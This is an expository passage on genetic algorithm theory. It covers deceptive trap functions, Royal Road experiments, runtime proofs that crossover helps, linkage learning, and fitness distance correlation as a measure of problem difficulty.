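Kalyanmoy Deb and Goldberg worked out when a function of this kind is fully deceptive. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, restate the result. Write f_u for the score of an n-bit string with u 1s, and let the all-1s string be the best. Three conditions together are sufficient:

1. f_n > f_0, so the all-1s string beats the all-0s string.
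2. f_0 + f_1 > f_n + f_(n−1).
3. f_i ≥ f_j whenever i is between 1 and n/2 and j is more than i but at most n − i. Roughly, strings with few 1s score at least as well as strings with more.

The second condition compares schemata that fix all but one position. On four bits, 000* contains one string with no 1s and one with a single 1, while 111* contains one with three 1s and one with four. The strings in 000* must have a higher average fitness than those in 111*.

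Yang's example is not quite fully deceptive, because 0.6 + 0.4 equals 1 + 0 and the two schemata tie. Raising the score of the all-0s string slightly makes the function fully deceptive. If the score falls linearly from the all-0s string to zero at n − 1 ones, the second condition requires the all-0s string to score more than (n − 1)/(2n − 3) of the maximum. This threshold is two thirds for three bits, 60% for four and just over half for long strings.

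Deb and colleagues also built functions with several best strings. One six-bit function has two, 000000 and 111111, and 20 attractors, which are the strings with three 1s. Five copies in a row make a 30-bit problem with 22^5, or about 5.2 million, combinations of best strings and attractors, of which only 32 are optimal.

### What a trap costs a simple search

Consider a trap that covers the whole string, with the lowest score at n − 1 ones. A search that flips one bit at a time and never accepts a loss almost always ends on the all-0s string and stays there for good. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm can escape, but slowly:

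1. From a random start, it removes 1s just as it would add them on OneMax, and reaches the all-0s string in order n log n steps.
2. Only the all-1s string scores higher, so the next improvement must flip all n bits at once.
3. With a mutation rate of 1/n this has a probability of 1/n^n per step, so the wait is n^n steps on average.

For n = 20 that is about 10^26 steps, whereas testing every string takes about a million. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) describes the trap as the hardest function for this algorithm among those with a single best string.

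Short traps are much less dangerous than long ones. In Goldberg's three-bit function, a search that always takes the steepest uphill step reaches 111 from four of the eight strings. These are 111 itself and 011, 101 and 110, which each have 111 as their best neighbour. In general, such a search reaches the global optimum of an n-bit trap from n + 1 of the 2^n strings, which is half of them for three bits, about 1% for ten and 0.002% for twenty.

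Test problems therefore usually join many short traps and add up their scores. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)* (2024) bounds the time the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes on m traps of k bits each by a constant times ln m · (mk)^k. To repair a given trap, the algorithm must flip all k of its bits and leave the correct traps unchanged, which happens about once in (mk)^k steps. The factor ln m comes from waiting for the last few traps. The table applies the bound to 60-bit strings, ignoring the constant.

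| Bits per trap | Number of traps | Bound on steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 650,000 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 million |
| 5 | 12 | 1.9 billion |
| 6 | 10 | 110 billion |
| 10 | 6 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

There are about 1.2 × 10^18 strings of 60 bits, so with ten-bit traps the bound is no better than testing them all. All the problems in the table are deceptive, but the amount of search they need depends mostly on how many bits must change together.

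### Is deception the source of difficulty?

The argument that deception makes problems hard rested on how a genetic algorithm was supposed to work. Selection acts first on short schemata, which are common in any population. If their average fitness favors the wrong bits, the algorithm discards the bits it needs before they occur together. Yang cites a claim by Whitley that only problems with some degree of deception are challenging for genetic algorithms. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* gives a more careful argument, that deceptive functions are in some sense the hardest test because they are designed to work against the algorithm's own mechanism. This is a good reason to use them as tests, but it doesn't show that hard problems in general are deceptive.

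John Grefenstette's 1993 paper *Deception Considered Harmful* attacked this reasoning. According to Stillwell (2001), he argued that much of the theory relied on an unstated assumption, the static building block hypothesis, which holds that among competing short schemata, a genetic algorithm converges to the one with the best average over all the strings that match it. But the algorithm samples only its current population, which selection soon makes unrepresentative of those strings. Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, also argues that a schema has no single fitness, since it can be well above average in one population and not in another. In the two-bit example above, strings that start with 1 are worse on average at first and better later.

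Grefenstette gave two counterexamples. In the first, the static averages mislead but the algorithm succeeds. Two numbers x_1 and x_2 between 0 and 1 take ten bits each, and the fitness is

- x_1² + 10x_2² if x_2 is below 0.995,
- 2(1 − x_1)² + 10x_2² otherwise.

The best candidate has x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1. The first formula applies to more than 99% of the strings, so strings whose x_1 begins with a 1 score about half a point more on average. A standard genetic algorithm still optimizes this function easily, because the term 10x_2² dominates and x_2 converges towards 1 first. Once the population consists of strings with x_2 above 0.995, the second formula applies to all of them, and strings whose x_1 begins with a 0 score about one point more on average.

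In the second counterexample, the static averages favour the best string, but the algorithm fails. Each string encodes a ten-bit number x between 0 and 1, and its fitness is x², except that x = 0 scores 2,048. This score gives every schema containing the best string a higher average than its competitors. With one fixed bit, for instance, such a schema averages at least 2,048/512 = 4, while a schema without the best string can't average more than 1. But a random population of 100 strings misses the best string about nine times in ten, and among the other strings fitness rises with x, so selection pushes the population towards x = 1.

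The needle function strengthens the objection. Any schema that contains the needle has an average above zero, and all its competitors average exactly zero. The static averages are therefore never misleading, yet no problem is harder for the best possible search. The needle function also meets Stewart Wilson's definition of a "GA-easy" problem, quoted by Forrest and Mitchell, which requires that the fittest schema in every complete set of competitors contain the best string.

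The main experimental case was Tanese's sums of parities, on which the genetic algorithm did poorly with 32-bit strings. Tanese had expected the versions with parities over few positions to be easy. But on 64 functions with parities over four positions, with five runs each, the genetic algorithm found the optimum at least once for only three functions. Splitting the population into separate groups raised this to 15 at best, and simple hill climbing reached 23. Goldberg suggested that deception, or partial deception, was the cause.

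Forrest and Mitchell tested other explanations on parities over eight positions:

- Perhaps crossover was breaking up good combinations. Without crossover, the best string the algorithm found averaged 88.4% of the maximum, compared with 88.1% with it, so crossover made no real difference.
- Perhaps the interacting positions were too far apart. Confining each parity to a window of ten positions raised the average to 92.3%, but the algorithm still never found the optimum.
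- Perhaps the parities overlapped too much. On 128-bit strings, where they overlap far less, the average was 99.97%, and even without crossover the algorithm found the optimum in 17 of 20 runs.

Overlap was the main cause. On 32 bits, the population settled on a compromise between the parities by about generation 30. A secondary cause was that short schemata gave no information, so crossover had nothing useful to combine.

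Neither cause is deception. Forrest and Mitchell prove that, for any function of Tanese's kind, in every set of competing schemata at least one with the highest average contains the best string. Because the best string satisfies every parity, a schema that contains it gets the full value of each parity that lies within its fixed positions and zero on average from the rest, and no competitor can get more. But several schemata can tie for the highest average, and some of those may contain only strings that score well below the best one. In a five-bit example, 1111* ties for the highest average, but its two strings score 0 and 2 while the best string, 10100, scores 6. Whether that counts as deception depends on the definition, and Forrest and Mitchell leave open whether Tanese's own functions contain it.

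They also point out that a genetic algorithm can easily solve a problem that is only slightly deceptive, and that missing the optimum may not matter, since the attractor on Goldberg's function scores 28 out of 30, which is good enough for many purposes. They recommend reserving "GA-hard" for problems on which a genetic algorithm actually performs badly. In *Pareto Optimality, GA-easiness and Deception*, Louis and Rawlins describe partially deceptive problems that are easy for genetic algorithms with crossover and hard for hill climbers.

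### Deception depends on the method

A trap misleads only searches that move in small steps towards higher scores. A search that climbs to the all-0s string and then tests its complement solves the problem. For n = 100 this takes about 450 tests, roughly one more than OneMax takes.

Other methods escape without such a specific trick. *Fast Artificial Immune Systems* (2018) proves that an algorithm whose mutation operator can flip many or all of the bits at once takes, with suitable settings, on the order of n log n steps to solve the full-length trap. Frequency fitness assignment prefers strings whose score has come up less often so far, whether or not that score is high. The trap only relabels the scores of OneMax, giving each number of 1s a different value, so this method behaves the same way on both problems. In *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020), 3,333 runs on the trap took almost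 exactly as long as runs on OneMax. A follow-up, *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021), reports the same for functions with a band of very low scores just before the optimum. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs on the order of n^w steps to cross a band of width w.

Changing the encoding can also remove deception. Liepins and Vose give a fully deceptive function for every string length above two, and a recoding that makes it fully easy. In the three-bit case, with scores multiplied by six, strings with zero, one, two and three 1s score 5, 2, 0 and 6. In the recoding, the string a, b, c stands for the old string whose bits are b + c, a + c and a + b + c, where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

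| New code | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old string | 000 | 111 | 101 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 110 | 001 |
| Score | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After the recoding, the best string is 001, and every comparison of one or two positions favours it. The old attractor, 000, now differs from it in only one position. However, Forrest and Mitchell note that finding such a recoding for an unfamiliar problem is usually impractical.

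The complement trick has a similar weakness. Suppose a 60-bit problem consists of 20 copies of Goldberg's function, and a search flips random single bits and keeps the improvements. Each copy ends on 111 with probability 1/4 and on 000 otherwise, so on average five copies are right and 15 are wrong. Complementing the whole string corrects the 15 wrong copies but makes the other five wrong. To do better, the search needs information about which bits belong to the same copy.

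Yang tries to infer this from the population. In about one string in a hundred, the method flips at once all positions on which at least 85% of the population agrees. On ten copies of Goldberg's function, with a budget of 20,000 evaluations, an ordinary genetic algorithm with a low mutation rate found the optimum in 5 of 100 runs, and the modified one found it in 81. At a somewhat higher mutation rate, they found it in 31 and 86 runs. At a rate of one flip per string, the new operator made little difference. It did no visible harm on OneMax, probably because selection quickly removes the few strings it makes worse.

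Even a search that climbs one bit at a time may need only a small change to get past dips in fitness. Belding designed a 64-bit function that rewards blocks of 1s but subtracts 0.1 for certain partial steps between one block and the next. These dips stop a hill climber that never accepts a loss, but a genetic algorithm does well. A hill climber that is given the depth of the dips and accepts losses of that size beats the genetic algorithm.

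All these escapes exploit some regularity in where the best string lies or how the scores vary. A randomly placed needle has no such regularity. The complement of a failed guess is no more likely to be the needle than any other untested string, and frequency fitness assignment can only walk at random, because every string it meets before the needle has the same score. A trap also loses its regularity if its best string is at a random place on the slope instead of at the complement of the attractor. The slope then gives no information about where the best string is, and finding it is again a needle-in-a-haystack problem.

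## Do building blocks exist, and does recombining them speed up search?

Researchers designed deceptive functions to defeat an algorithm that assembles good solutions from short, fit schemata, called building blocks. It is less clear that genetic algorithms work this way on other problems. On a function designed to suit them, a simple hill climber was ten times faster than a genetic algorithm. Theorists have since proved that crossover can greatly reduce search, but their proofs depend on a diverse population. When the bits of a block interact strongly, the algorithm also needs information about which positions belong together.

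### The schema theorem and the building block hypothesis

Holland's schema theorem gives a lower bound on how many strings in the next generation will match a given schema. Let L be the string length, p_c the rate of one-point crossover and p_m the mutation rate per bit. The schema has o fixed positions, and d is the distance between the first and the last of them. If m strings match it now, the expected number in the next generation is at least

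m · (average fitness of those m strings / average fitness of the population) · (1 − p_c · d/(L − 1)) · (1 − p_m)^o.

The fraction represents the effect of selection. The last two factors are the probabilities that crossover does not cut the schema and that mutation does not change it.

With 64-bit strings, a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.005, the last two factors multiply to 0.89 for a schema that fixes eight adjacent positions. If its strings are 1.5 times as fit as the average, their number should grow by at least 33% per generation. For a schema that fixes the first eight and the last eight positions, the product is only 0.28, so the same fitness advantage gives a lower bound of 0.42 copies per string in the next generation. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for short schemata with few fixed positions, which are the building blocks.

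The building block hypothesis adds that crossover combines such schemata into longer, fitter ones, and that genetic algorithms find good solutions this way. The schema theorem does not prove this. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, point out that the theorem does not describe how new schemata arise and accounts for crossover only as a source of loss. It also covers only one generation at a time and does not compare genetic algorithms with other methods, so it does not support the common belief that they beat hill climbers on hard problems.

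The hypothesis needs further assumptions about the problem. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) lists three strong ones: basic building blocks are abundant, each block's fixed positions lie close together, and blocks reinforce one another at every level of a hierarchy.

### The Royal Road experiments

To test the hypothesis, Mitchell and colleagues designed a function that met these assumptions. It divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. A block of eight 1s earns 8 points, a complete pair of neighbouring blocks earns 16 more, a complete half earns 32 more, and the all-1s string earns another 64. Crossover should be able to combine completed blocks into larger ones, level by level.

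In 50 runs with 128 strings each, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 590 generations with crossover and 1,022 without it. A hill climber never found the best string in the equivalent of 2,000 generations. But the intermediate rewards for pairs and halves had slowed the genetic algorithm down, since it needed only 427 generations when the researchers removed them.

The cause was hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes the first block, and its second block reads 10010110. Selection copies the whole string, including the four 0s in the second block, and after a few generations nearly every string may have 0s in those positions. Crossover between two strings that both have a 0 in a position cannot produce a 1 there, so the algorithm has to wait for mutation. The effect is strongest close to the successful block, because crossover rarely separates neighbouring positions. Extra rewards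 for completing neighbouring blocks make it worse. A string with two such blocks scores 32 and a string with one block scores 8, so the first takes over the population and useful blocks elsewhere disappear.

The better-known comparison uses an even simpler function, R1, which gives 8 points for each complete block and no bonus for combining blocks. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest ran a genetic algorithm and three hill climbers 200 times each on R1.

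| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |

Random-mutation hill climbing, another name for randomized local search, accepts ties. Steepest ascent takes the best one-bit flip and next ascent takes the first improvement it finds, but both accept only strict improvements and restart from a new random string when there are none. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes: Royal Road Functions*, attribute the large difference in performance to how the algorithms handle ties.

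Accepting ties matters so much on R1 because a single flip raises the score only if it completes a block. A climber that accepts only improvements can therefore reach the top only from a string in which every block already has at least seven 1s. A random block has that property with probability 9/256, and all eight blocks do with probability (9/256)^8, or about one in 430 billion. A climber that accepts ties can also move between strings with equal scores, so it isn't limited to those starting points.

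### What each method should cost

Mitchell and colleagues also worked out what the search should cost for N blocks of K bits. For random-mutation hill climbing:

1. Completing a single block takes slightly more than 2^K flips within that block. For K = 8 the exact average is 301.2.
2. While j blocks are still incomplete, only a share j/N of all flips falls in one of them. The rest are wasted, because the climber rejects any flip that breaks a complete block.
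3. The wait for the next block is therefore about 2^K · N/j flips.
4. Adding up the waits from j = N down to j = 1 gives 2^K · N · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or roughly 2^K · N · ln N.

With 301.2 in place of 2^K and N = 8 this comes to 6,549, close to the measured 6,179.

The benchmark was an idealised genetic algorithm that knows the blocks in advance. It draws a new random string at every step and copies any block it has not seen before into a saved string. A random string contains a given K-bit block with probability 1/2^K, so when j blocks are missing, finding the next one takes about 2^K/j draws on average. Finding all N blocks therefore takes about 2^K · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws, or roughly 2^K · ln N. For R1 that is about 700 evaluations, and the real genetic algorithm took almost 90 times as many.

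The idealised algorithm gains its factor of N because each new string tests all N blocks at once, while a bit flip tests only one. Holland called this implicit parallelism. Hitchhiking destroys this parallelism in a real population because strings that share the same 0s are no longer independent samples.

A real genetic algorithm can approach the ideal, but its settings have to balance conflicting requirements. Selection has to be strong enough to preserve blocks but weak enough to prevent hitchhiking. Mutation has to keep every position varied without breaking blocks. Crossover has to combine blocks faster than new ones appear, and the string must have enough blocks for the factor-of-N speedup to matter.

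The researchers designed another function, R4, with these conditions in mind. It has 16 blocks of eight bits. A string scores 1 if it has no complete block, 1.2 if it has at least one, 1.4 for a complete pair, 1.6 for a complete group of four and 1.8 for a complete group of eight. The small differences in score keep selection weak. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and random-mutation hill climbing took similar times to complete a first block. The genetic algorithm was much faster at completing a pair and a group of four, and it completed a group of four about twice as often. Neither completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

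This is weak evidence for the building block hypothesis. R4 does not raise the score for a second block unless it completes a pair, so a hill climber with three unpaired blocks can lose two of them without lowering its score. A population can keep different blocks in different strings, so part of the genetic algorithm's advantage probably comes from this scoring rule.

### The first proofs that crossover helps

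Six years after the first Royal Road paper, there was still no proof that crossover helps a standard genetic algorithm on any particular function. Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, supplied one. Their function, Jump, rewards 1s as OneMax does but has a gap of width k just before the best string. With n = 6 and k = 2, the scores are:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
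|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

Any search that climbs this function soon reaches a string with n − k ones. From there, mutation has to flip all k remaining 0s at once, which takes on the order of n^k steps. Crossover can be faster if two strings have their 0s in different places. Uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, can turn 001111 and 110011 into 111111. It has to pick the 1 at each of the 2k positions where the parents differ, so it succeeds with probability 1/4^k, which is 1/16 here. For constant k, Jansen and Wegener prove an expected time of order n² log n for their genetic algorithm.

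The difficult part of the proof is showing that suitable parents exist. The strings that first reach the plateau may be nearly identical. Mutation then moves their 0s until at most one string in 2k has a 0 at any given position. Each string has k 0s, so at most half of the population has a 0 in any of the same positions, and a random partner is suitable at least half of the time.

Jansen and Wegener could not tell how crossover would affect this spreading, so they made it extremely rare, with a rate of 1/(n log n), or once in several hundred steps for n = 100. Practical genetic algorithms use rates such as 0.7. Jansen and Wegener's algorithm also had a population of n strings and rejected offspring identical to a parent.

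The gap is larger for their next functions, in *Real Royal Road Functions*, which take polynomial time with crossover and exponential time for any evolution strategy that uses only mutation and selection. Sudholt (2018) explains the version for one-point crossover in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*. The score rewards 1s up to two thirds of the string, then rewards gathering them into one unbroken run. Strings with more 1s score badly, except for the all-1s string, which is the best. With nine bits, a population can reach both 111111000 and 000111111, and crossover with any cut in the middle third can join them into 111111111. Mutation alone would have to flip a third of the string at once to get there. When scores tie, the algorithm discards strings with many duplicates, which keeps runs at different positions in the population. The original functions needed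 a population that grows with the length of the string, but Storch and Wegener, in *Real Royal Road Functions for Constant Population Size*, constructed others for which a constant number of strings is enough.

These functions prove that crossover can be essential, but they are little evidence of how often it is, because their designers made two plateau strings fit together exactly.

### How diverse does the population have to be?

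Later work on Jump mostly tried to remove the unrealistic crossover rate. According to *How Population Diversity Influences the Efficiency of Crossover* (2024), good bounds required either crossover so rare that it did not affect diversity or an added mechanism that kept strings apart. With frequent crossover and no such mechanism, theorists could show only that the population keeps some variety. When two parents differ in a few positions, mutation has to make k−1 flips instead of k, so the bound falls from n^k to n^(k−1).

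Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024), in *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k*, analysed a more realistic algorithm in which each pair of parents produces several offspring and only the fittest competes for a place in the population. With a crossover rate of order 1/k and a population of at least order kn, diversity rises almost to its maximum, and a constant share of crossovers have parents with no 0 in common. The final jump then takes on the order of 4^k/p_c steps. The proof requires k to be small compared with √n. They conjecture that the result also holds with a single offspring per pair, and experiments suggest that ordinary genetic algorithms are much faster than the proven bounds.

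Most of these proofs treat mutation as the only source of diversity and crossover as a threat to it. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) shows that crossover can also build diversity if the algorithm regularly chooses the two most distant strings as parents. Mutation occasionally produces a pair further apart than any before. A single such pair is easily lost, because the algorithm discards a random string among those that tie for the lowest score. But crossing the two produces new strings that are just as far from others in the population. For example, 001111 and 110011 can produce 010111 and, in another crossover, 101011, which are also as far apart as possible. Once several such pairs exist, the maximum distance rarely falls before mutation raises it again.

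The table compares the growth of the bounds, ignoring constant factors.

| Algorithm | Bound on evaluations | n = 100, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation only | n^k | 10^12 |
| Frequent crossover, random parents | n^(k−1) | 10^10 |
| Frequent crossover, most distant parents | k · 4^k · n · log n | 11 million |
| Strong mechanisms for preserving diversity | 4^k + n log n | 4,600 |

Opris and Antipov's proof requires a population of at least 640 · 4^(k−1) · ln n, or about three million strings in this example. It covers only values of k up to n/3 and does not apply to the usual random choice of parents.

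Jump is also unusually favorable to crossover. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that making progress through crossover generally reduces diversity, but on Jump the successful crossover ends the run, so the lost diversity doesn't matter. On R1 an algorithm has to combine blocks repeatedly, and every success causes more hitchhiking.

### When every bit is a building block

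OneMax is a less artificial test, since each 1 is a building block of length one. *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2014) proves that, on OneMax, uniform crossover makes a broad class of genetic algorithms at least twice as fast as any evolutionary algorithm that uses only standard bit mutation. Crossover reduces the leading term of the expected time from e · n ln n to (e/2) · n ln n.

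The gain comes from mutations that would otherwise be useless. Suppose mutation changes 110100 into 101100, losing one 1 and gaining another. The score is the same, so a search with a single string has made no progress. A population can keep both strings, which differ in two positions. Uniform crossover takes the 1 in both positions with probability 1/4, giving 111100. Because crossover makes such neutral changes useful, the best mutation rate for a simple algorithm of this kind rises from 1/n to about 1.618/n.

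The proof assumes that selection never favours worse strings, that the best of the parents and offspring survive, that ties go to strings with fewer duplicates, and that the population is moderate in size. Sudholt's experiments on royal road functions and other sums of blocks show similar gains, but there is no proof for those functions.

The speed-up is relative to mutation that flips each bit independently. At the best mutation rate, Sudholt's algorithm takes about 1.19 n ln n evaluations, slightly more than the n ln n of randomized local search. A specially designed algorithm by Benjamin Doerr, Carola Doerr and Franziska Ebel beats local search. It mutates heavily, picks the best mutant and crosses it with its parent to undo harmful changes. With an adaptive setting, it needs only on the order of n evaluations.

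The standard genetic algorithm, in contrast, fails on OneMax. Sudholt recounts a theorem by Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt that it needs exponential time, even with uniform crossover, when it selects in proportion to fitness and its population is smaller than about n^(1/4). On 100 bits, a string with 52 ones gets only 4% more copies than a string with 50, so selection hardly favors it.

### Blocks whose positions are unknown

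Crossover can break a block in a sum of traps, but not on OneMax, where each block is a single bit. For example, a 60-bit string can be made of 12 five-bit traps, each of which scores 5 for 11111, 4 for 00000, and less for every mixture.

The right blocks are easy to obtain. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao and Gallagher, 2024) shows that a random population of m · 2^k strings contains the best setting of each of m traps of k bits with probability at least 1 − m · e^(−m). In this case, the population is 384 strings and the probability is above 99.99%. The difficulty is combining these blocks without destroying them.

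If a string with 11111 in some block is crossed with a string with 00000 there, uniform crossover passes on 11111 intact with probability 1/32, and 00000 with the same probability. Otherwise it produces a mixture that scores worse than both. One-point crossover does better if the five positions are adjacent, because a random cut splits a given block only 7% of the time (4/59). But the user may not know which positions belong together, and if the first trap occupies positions 1, 13, 25, 37 and 49, the cut separates them 81% of the time. Renumbering the positions can therefore ruin one-point crossover, although it doesn't affect a search that flips random bits.

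Ordinary recombination therefore tends to fail on traps. According to *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm*, most crossover operators need exponentially many evaluations to solve them.

Crossover works much better if it exchanges whole groups of positions. The gene-pool optimal mixing algorithm (GOMEA) takes one string and, for each group in a list, copies in the bits at those positions from a random other string. It keeps each change only if the score rises. If each group is exactly one trap, the algorithm can never lose a correct block.

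Grouping the wrong positions together can mislead the search. An example adapted from Qiao and Gallagher uses three copies of Goldberg's three-bit function, in which 111 scores 30, 000 scores 28 and 011 scores 0. The first six positions form one group and the last three form another.

1. The string 111 011 011 scores 30.
2. Copying the first six bits of 000 000 110 gives 000 000 011, which scores 56. The algorithm accepts it and loses the correct block.
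3. Copying the last three bits of 010 111 000 gives 000 000 000, which scores 84. The best possible score is 90, and the string no longer contains any part of the best solution.

With the three correct groups, the algorithm would have rejected 000 in place of 111.

When GOMEA's variable groups are correct, Qiao and Gallagher derive a bound of order m³ · 2^k evaluations for m blocks of k bits. For 12 five-bit traps that is about 55,000, compared with a bound of 1.9 billion for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. They approximate the spread of correct blocks by a smooth curve and require m to be large enough compared with k. In their experiments on six four-bit traps, a genetic algorithm with uniform crossover and a rule for preserving diversity found the best string only about half the time, even though its initial population was large enough to almost certainly hold all the correct blocks and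 it had ten times GOMEA's budget.

### Learning which positions belong together

Linkage-learning methods try to infer the groups from the population. This is possible because selection changes how often values occur together. For example, if two copies of Goldberg's function are placed side by side and all 64 strings start in equal numbers, one round of selection in proportion to fitness leaves 43.3% of the strings with a 1 in the first position and 46.7% with a 1 in the second. If the two positions were unrelated, both would be 1 in 20.2% of the strings, but the actual share is 25%. For the first position of one copy and the second position of the other, the expected share is also 20.2% and the actual share is 20.0%. Counting pairs therefore reveals which positions interact, even though 0 is still more common than 1 at each position.

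The population has to be large enough for such differences to stand out from chance. With 100 strings, a share of 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference in the example. With 2,000 strings it is about 1 point.

*Designing Competent Mutation Operators via Probabilistic Model Building of Neighborhoods* measures the population size and number of evaluations needed by the extended compact genetic algorithm, which searches for the grouping that describes the population most compactly. On m traps of k bits, the population size grows as 2^k · m · log m and the number of evaluations as 2^k · m^1.5 · log m. Ignoring constants, that is about 950 strings and 3,300 evaluations for 12 five-bit traps. Although the algorithm is not given the groups, its number of evaluations grows more slowly with m than the bound for GOMEA with the groups given.

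Once the blocks are known, traps can be solved without crossover. The same work tests a method that identifies the blocks once, from the initial population, then takes the best string and tries different settings of one block at a time. With 12 known blocks of five bits, trying every setting of every block takes at most 12 · 32 = 384 evaluations. How the total number of evaluations grows with problem size is determined by the population needed to identify the blocks. The method works because each trap contributes to the score separately, and it suits problems whose blocks matter about equally.

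Linkage learning removes the assumption that a block's positions lie close together, but it keeps the others. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* objects that developers of linkage learning still take for granted that basic blocks are abundant and combine into better ones. This is true by design on traps and royal roads. The paper also argues that work on linkage drew attention away from explaining why simple genetic algorithms, which learn no linkage, adapt as well as they do.

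## Can difficulty be measured before the problem is solved?

Linkage learning helps on a sum of traps but is wasted effort on OneMax. If users could tell which kind of problem they had from a modest sample of scores, they could choose a method before using up the evaluation budget. In the 1990s researchers tried to measure difficulty with a single number, but every measure they proposed had counterexamples. The current practice is to compute many features of the landscape from a sample and train a model to predict which algorithm will do well.

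### Fitness distance correlation

The best-known single number is fitness distance correlation, which Forrest and Jones (1995) introduced. In heuristic search, an older branch of AI, an ideal heuristic tells the program how far it still is from the goal. Jones (1995), in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, measures how closely a fitness function comes to that ideal. The measure is the correlation between a string's fitness and its distance from the best string:

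r = (covariance of fitness and distance) / (standard deviation of fitness · standard deviation of distance).

Distance here is the number of bits in which the two strings differ. If fitness rises steadily towards the best string, r is −1. Vuculescu and colleagues give the usual thresholds. A problem is straightforward if r is −0.15 or lower, misleading if r is 0.15 or higher, and difficult in between.

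The three-bit NK landscape from the section on ruggedness has its best string at 111, so its scores group by distance as follows:

| Distance from 111 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 |

1. The average fitness is 0.475 and the average distance is 1.5.
2. The average of fitness times distance is 0.6625. Subtracting 0.475 · 1.5 = 0.7125 gives a covariance of −0.05.
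3. The standard deviations are 0.156 and 0.866, so r = −0.05/(0.156 · 0.866) = −0.37.

The landscape therefore counts as straightforward, although steepest ascent from half of its strings ends on the lower peak. Goldberg's deceptive three-bit function has an r of 0.32, which puts it in the misleading class.

Forrest and Jones report that the measure gave the expected answers on problems of widely varying difficulty. It also agreed with the surprising results on Tanese's functions and the Royal Road, and it could indicate when Gray coding, in which consecutive numbers differ by one bit, would work better than standard binary coding. Jones calls it "a remarkably reliable indicator", even though it uses no information about how a genetic algorithm works.

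Calculating the distances requires knowing the best string. Researchers can therefore use the measure to explain why a solved problem was hard, or to help compare test problems, but they cannot apply it directly to a new one.

### Two counterexamples

Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, suspected that a measure that ignores the operators must fail on some function, and built one where it does. Fitness depends on the number of switches between 0 and 1 along the string. A string scores 1 minus the ratio of its switches to the average number among strings equally far from the all-1s string, with a minimum of 0. For example, 11110000 has one switch, and eight-bit strings with four 0s average four, so it scores 0.75. The string 11111110 also has one switch, but eight-bit strings with a single 0 average only 1.75, so it scores 0.43. The all-1s string is the optimum, with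 a score of 1.

Flipping every bit of a string leaves its switches unchanged. For each string at distance d from the optimum, there is therefore another with the same score at distance n − d, so the correlation is zero. (Altenberg lowers the score of the all-0s string slightly so that there is only one optimum, which hardly changes the result.) Jones had found easy problems with a correlation near zero, but plots of fitness against distance showed that they were easy. Here, the plot shows no useful pattern either.

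One-point crossover can nevertheless solve the problem, since it joins 11110000 and 00001111 into 11111111. Altenberg ran a genetic algorithm with crossover and no mutation 200 times at each length:

| Bits | Population | Runs that found the optimum | Mean evaluations in those runs | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2,000 | 100% | 56,300 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 32 | 3,000 | 93% | 164,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
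| 50 | 10,000 | 41% | about 1 million | 1 in a billion |

Altenberg calls the function easy by comparison with random search, which would have to test half of all strings on average. Beating random search is weak evidence that a function is easy. Randomized local search solves a 50-bit OneMax in about 190 steps, whereas most of the 50-bit runs in this experiment failed because the population lost all its 1s or all its 0s in some region. The experiment still shows that a search can do far better than guessing when the correlation is zero.

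The correlation recovers if distance is the number of crossovers needed instead of the number of differing bits. For Zigzag, the three-bit function from the first section, the fitness distance correlation is −0.24 when distance is counted in one-bit flips and −0.94 when it is counted in tail flips, the crossover-like operator that can climb the function from any string. Altenberg also found that evolvability, the probability that an operator produces offspring fitter than their parents, predicted success on the switch function. But the evolvability figures came from runs of the genetic algorithm, so they were not available in advance.

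Ridge functions are the opposite case, since they look misleading but are easy. Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith (1998), in *Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions*, report that a genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber easily optimised every one they tested. In a typical ridge function on n-bit strings, the strings with a run of 1s followed by 0s form a path, and each scores n plus its number of 1s. Every other string scores its number of 0s. Away from the path, scores rise towards the all-0s string, where the path starts. The path then leads to the optimum, the all-1s string, one flip at a time. On 20 bits the correlation is above 0.99, which is about as misleading as possible, yet randomized local search needs at most about 460 steps on average.

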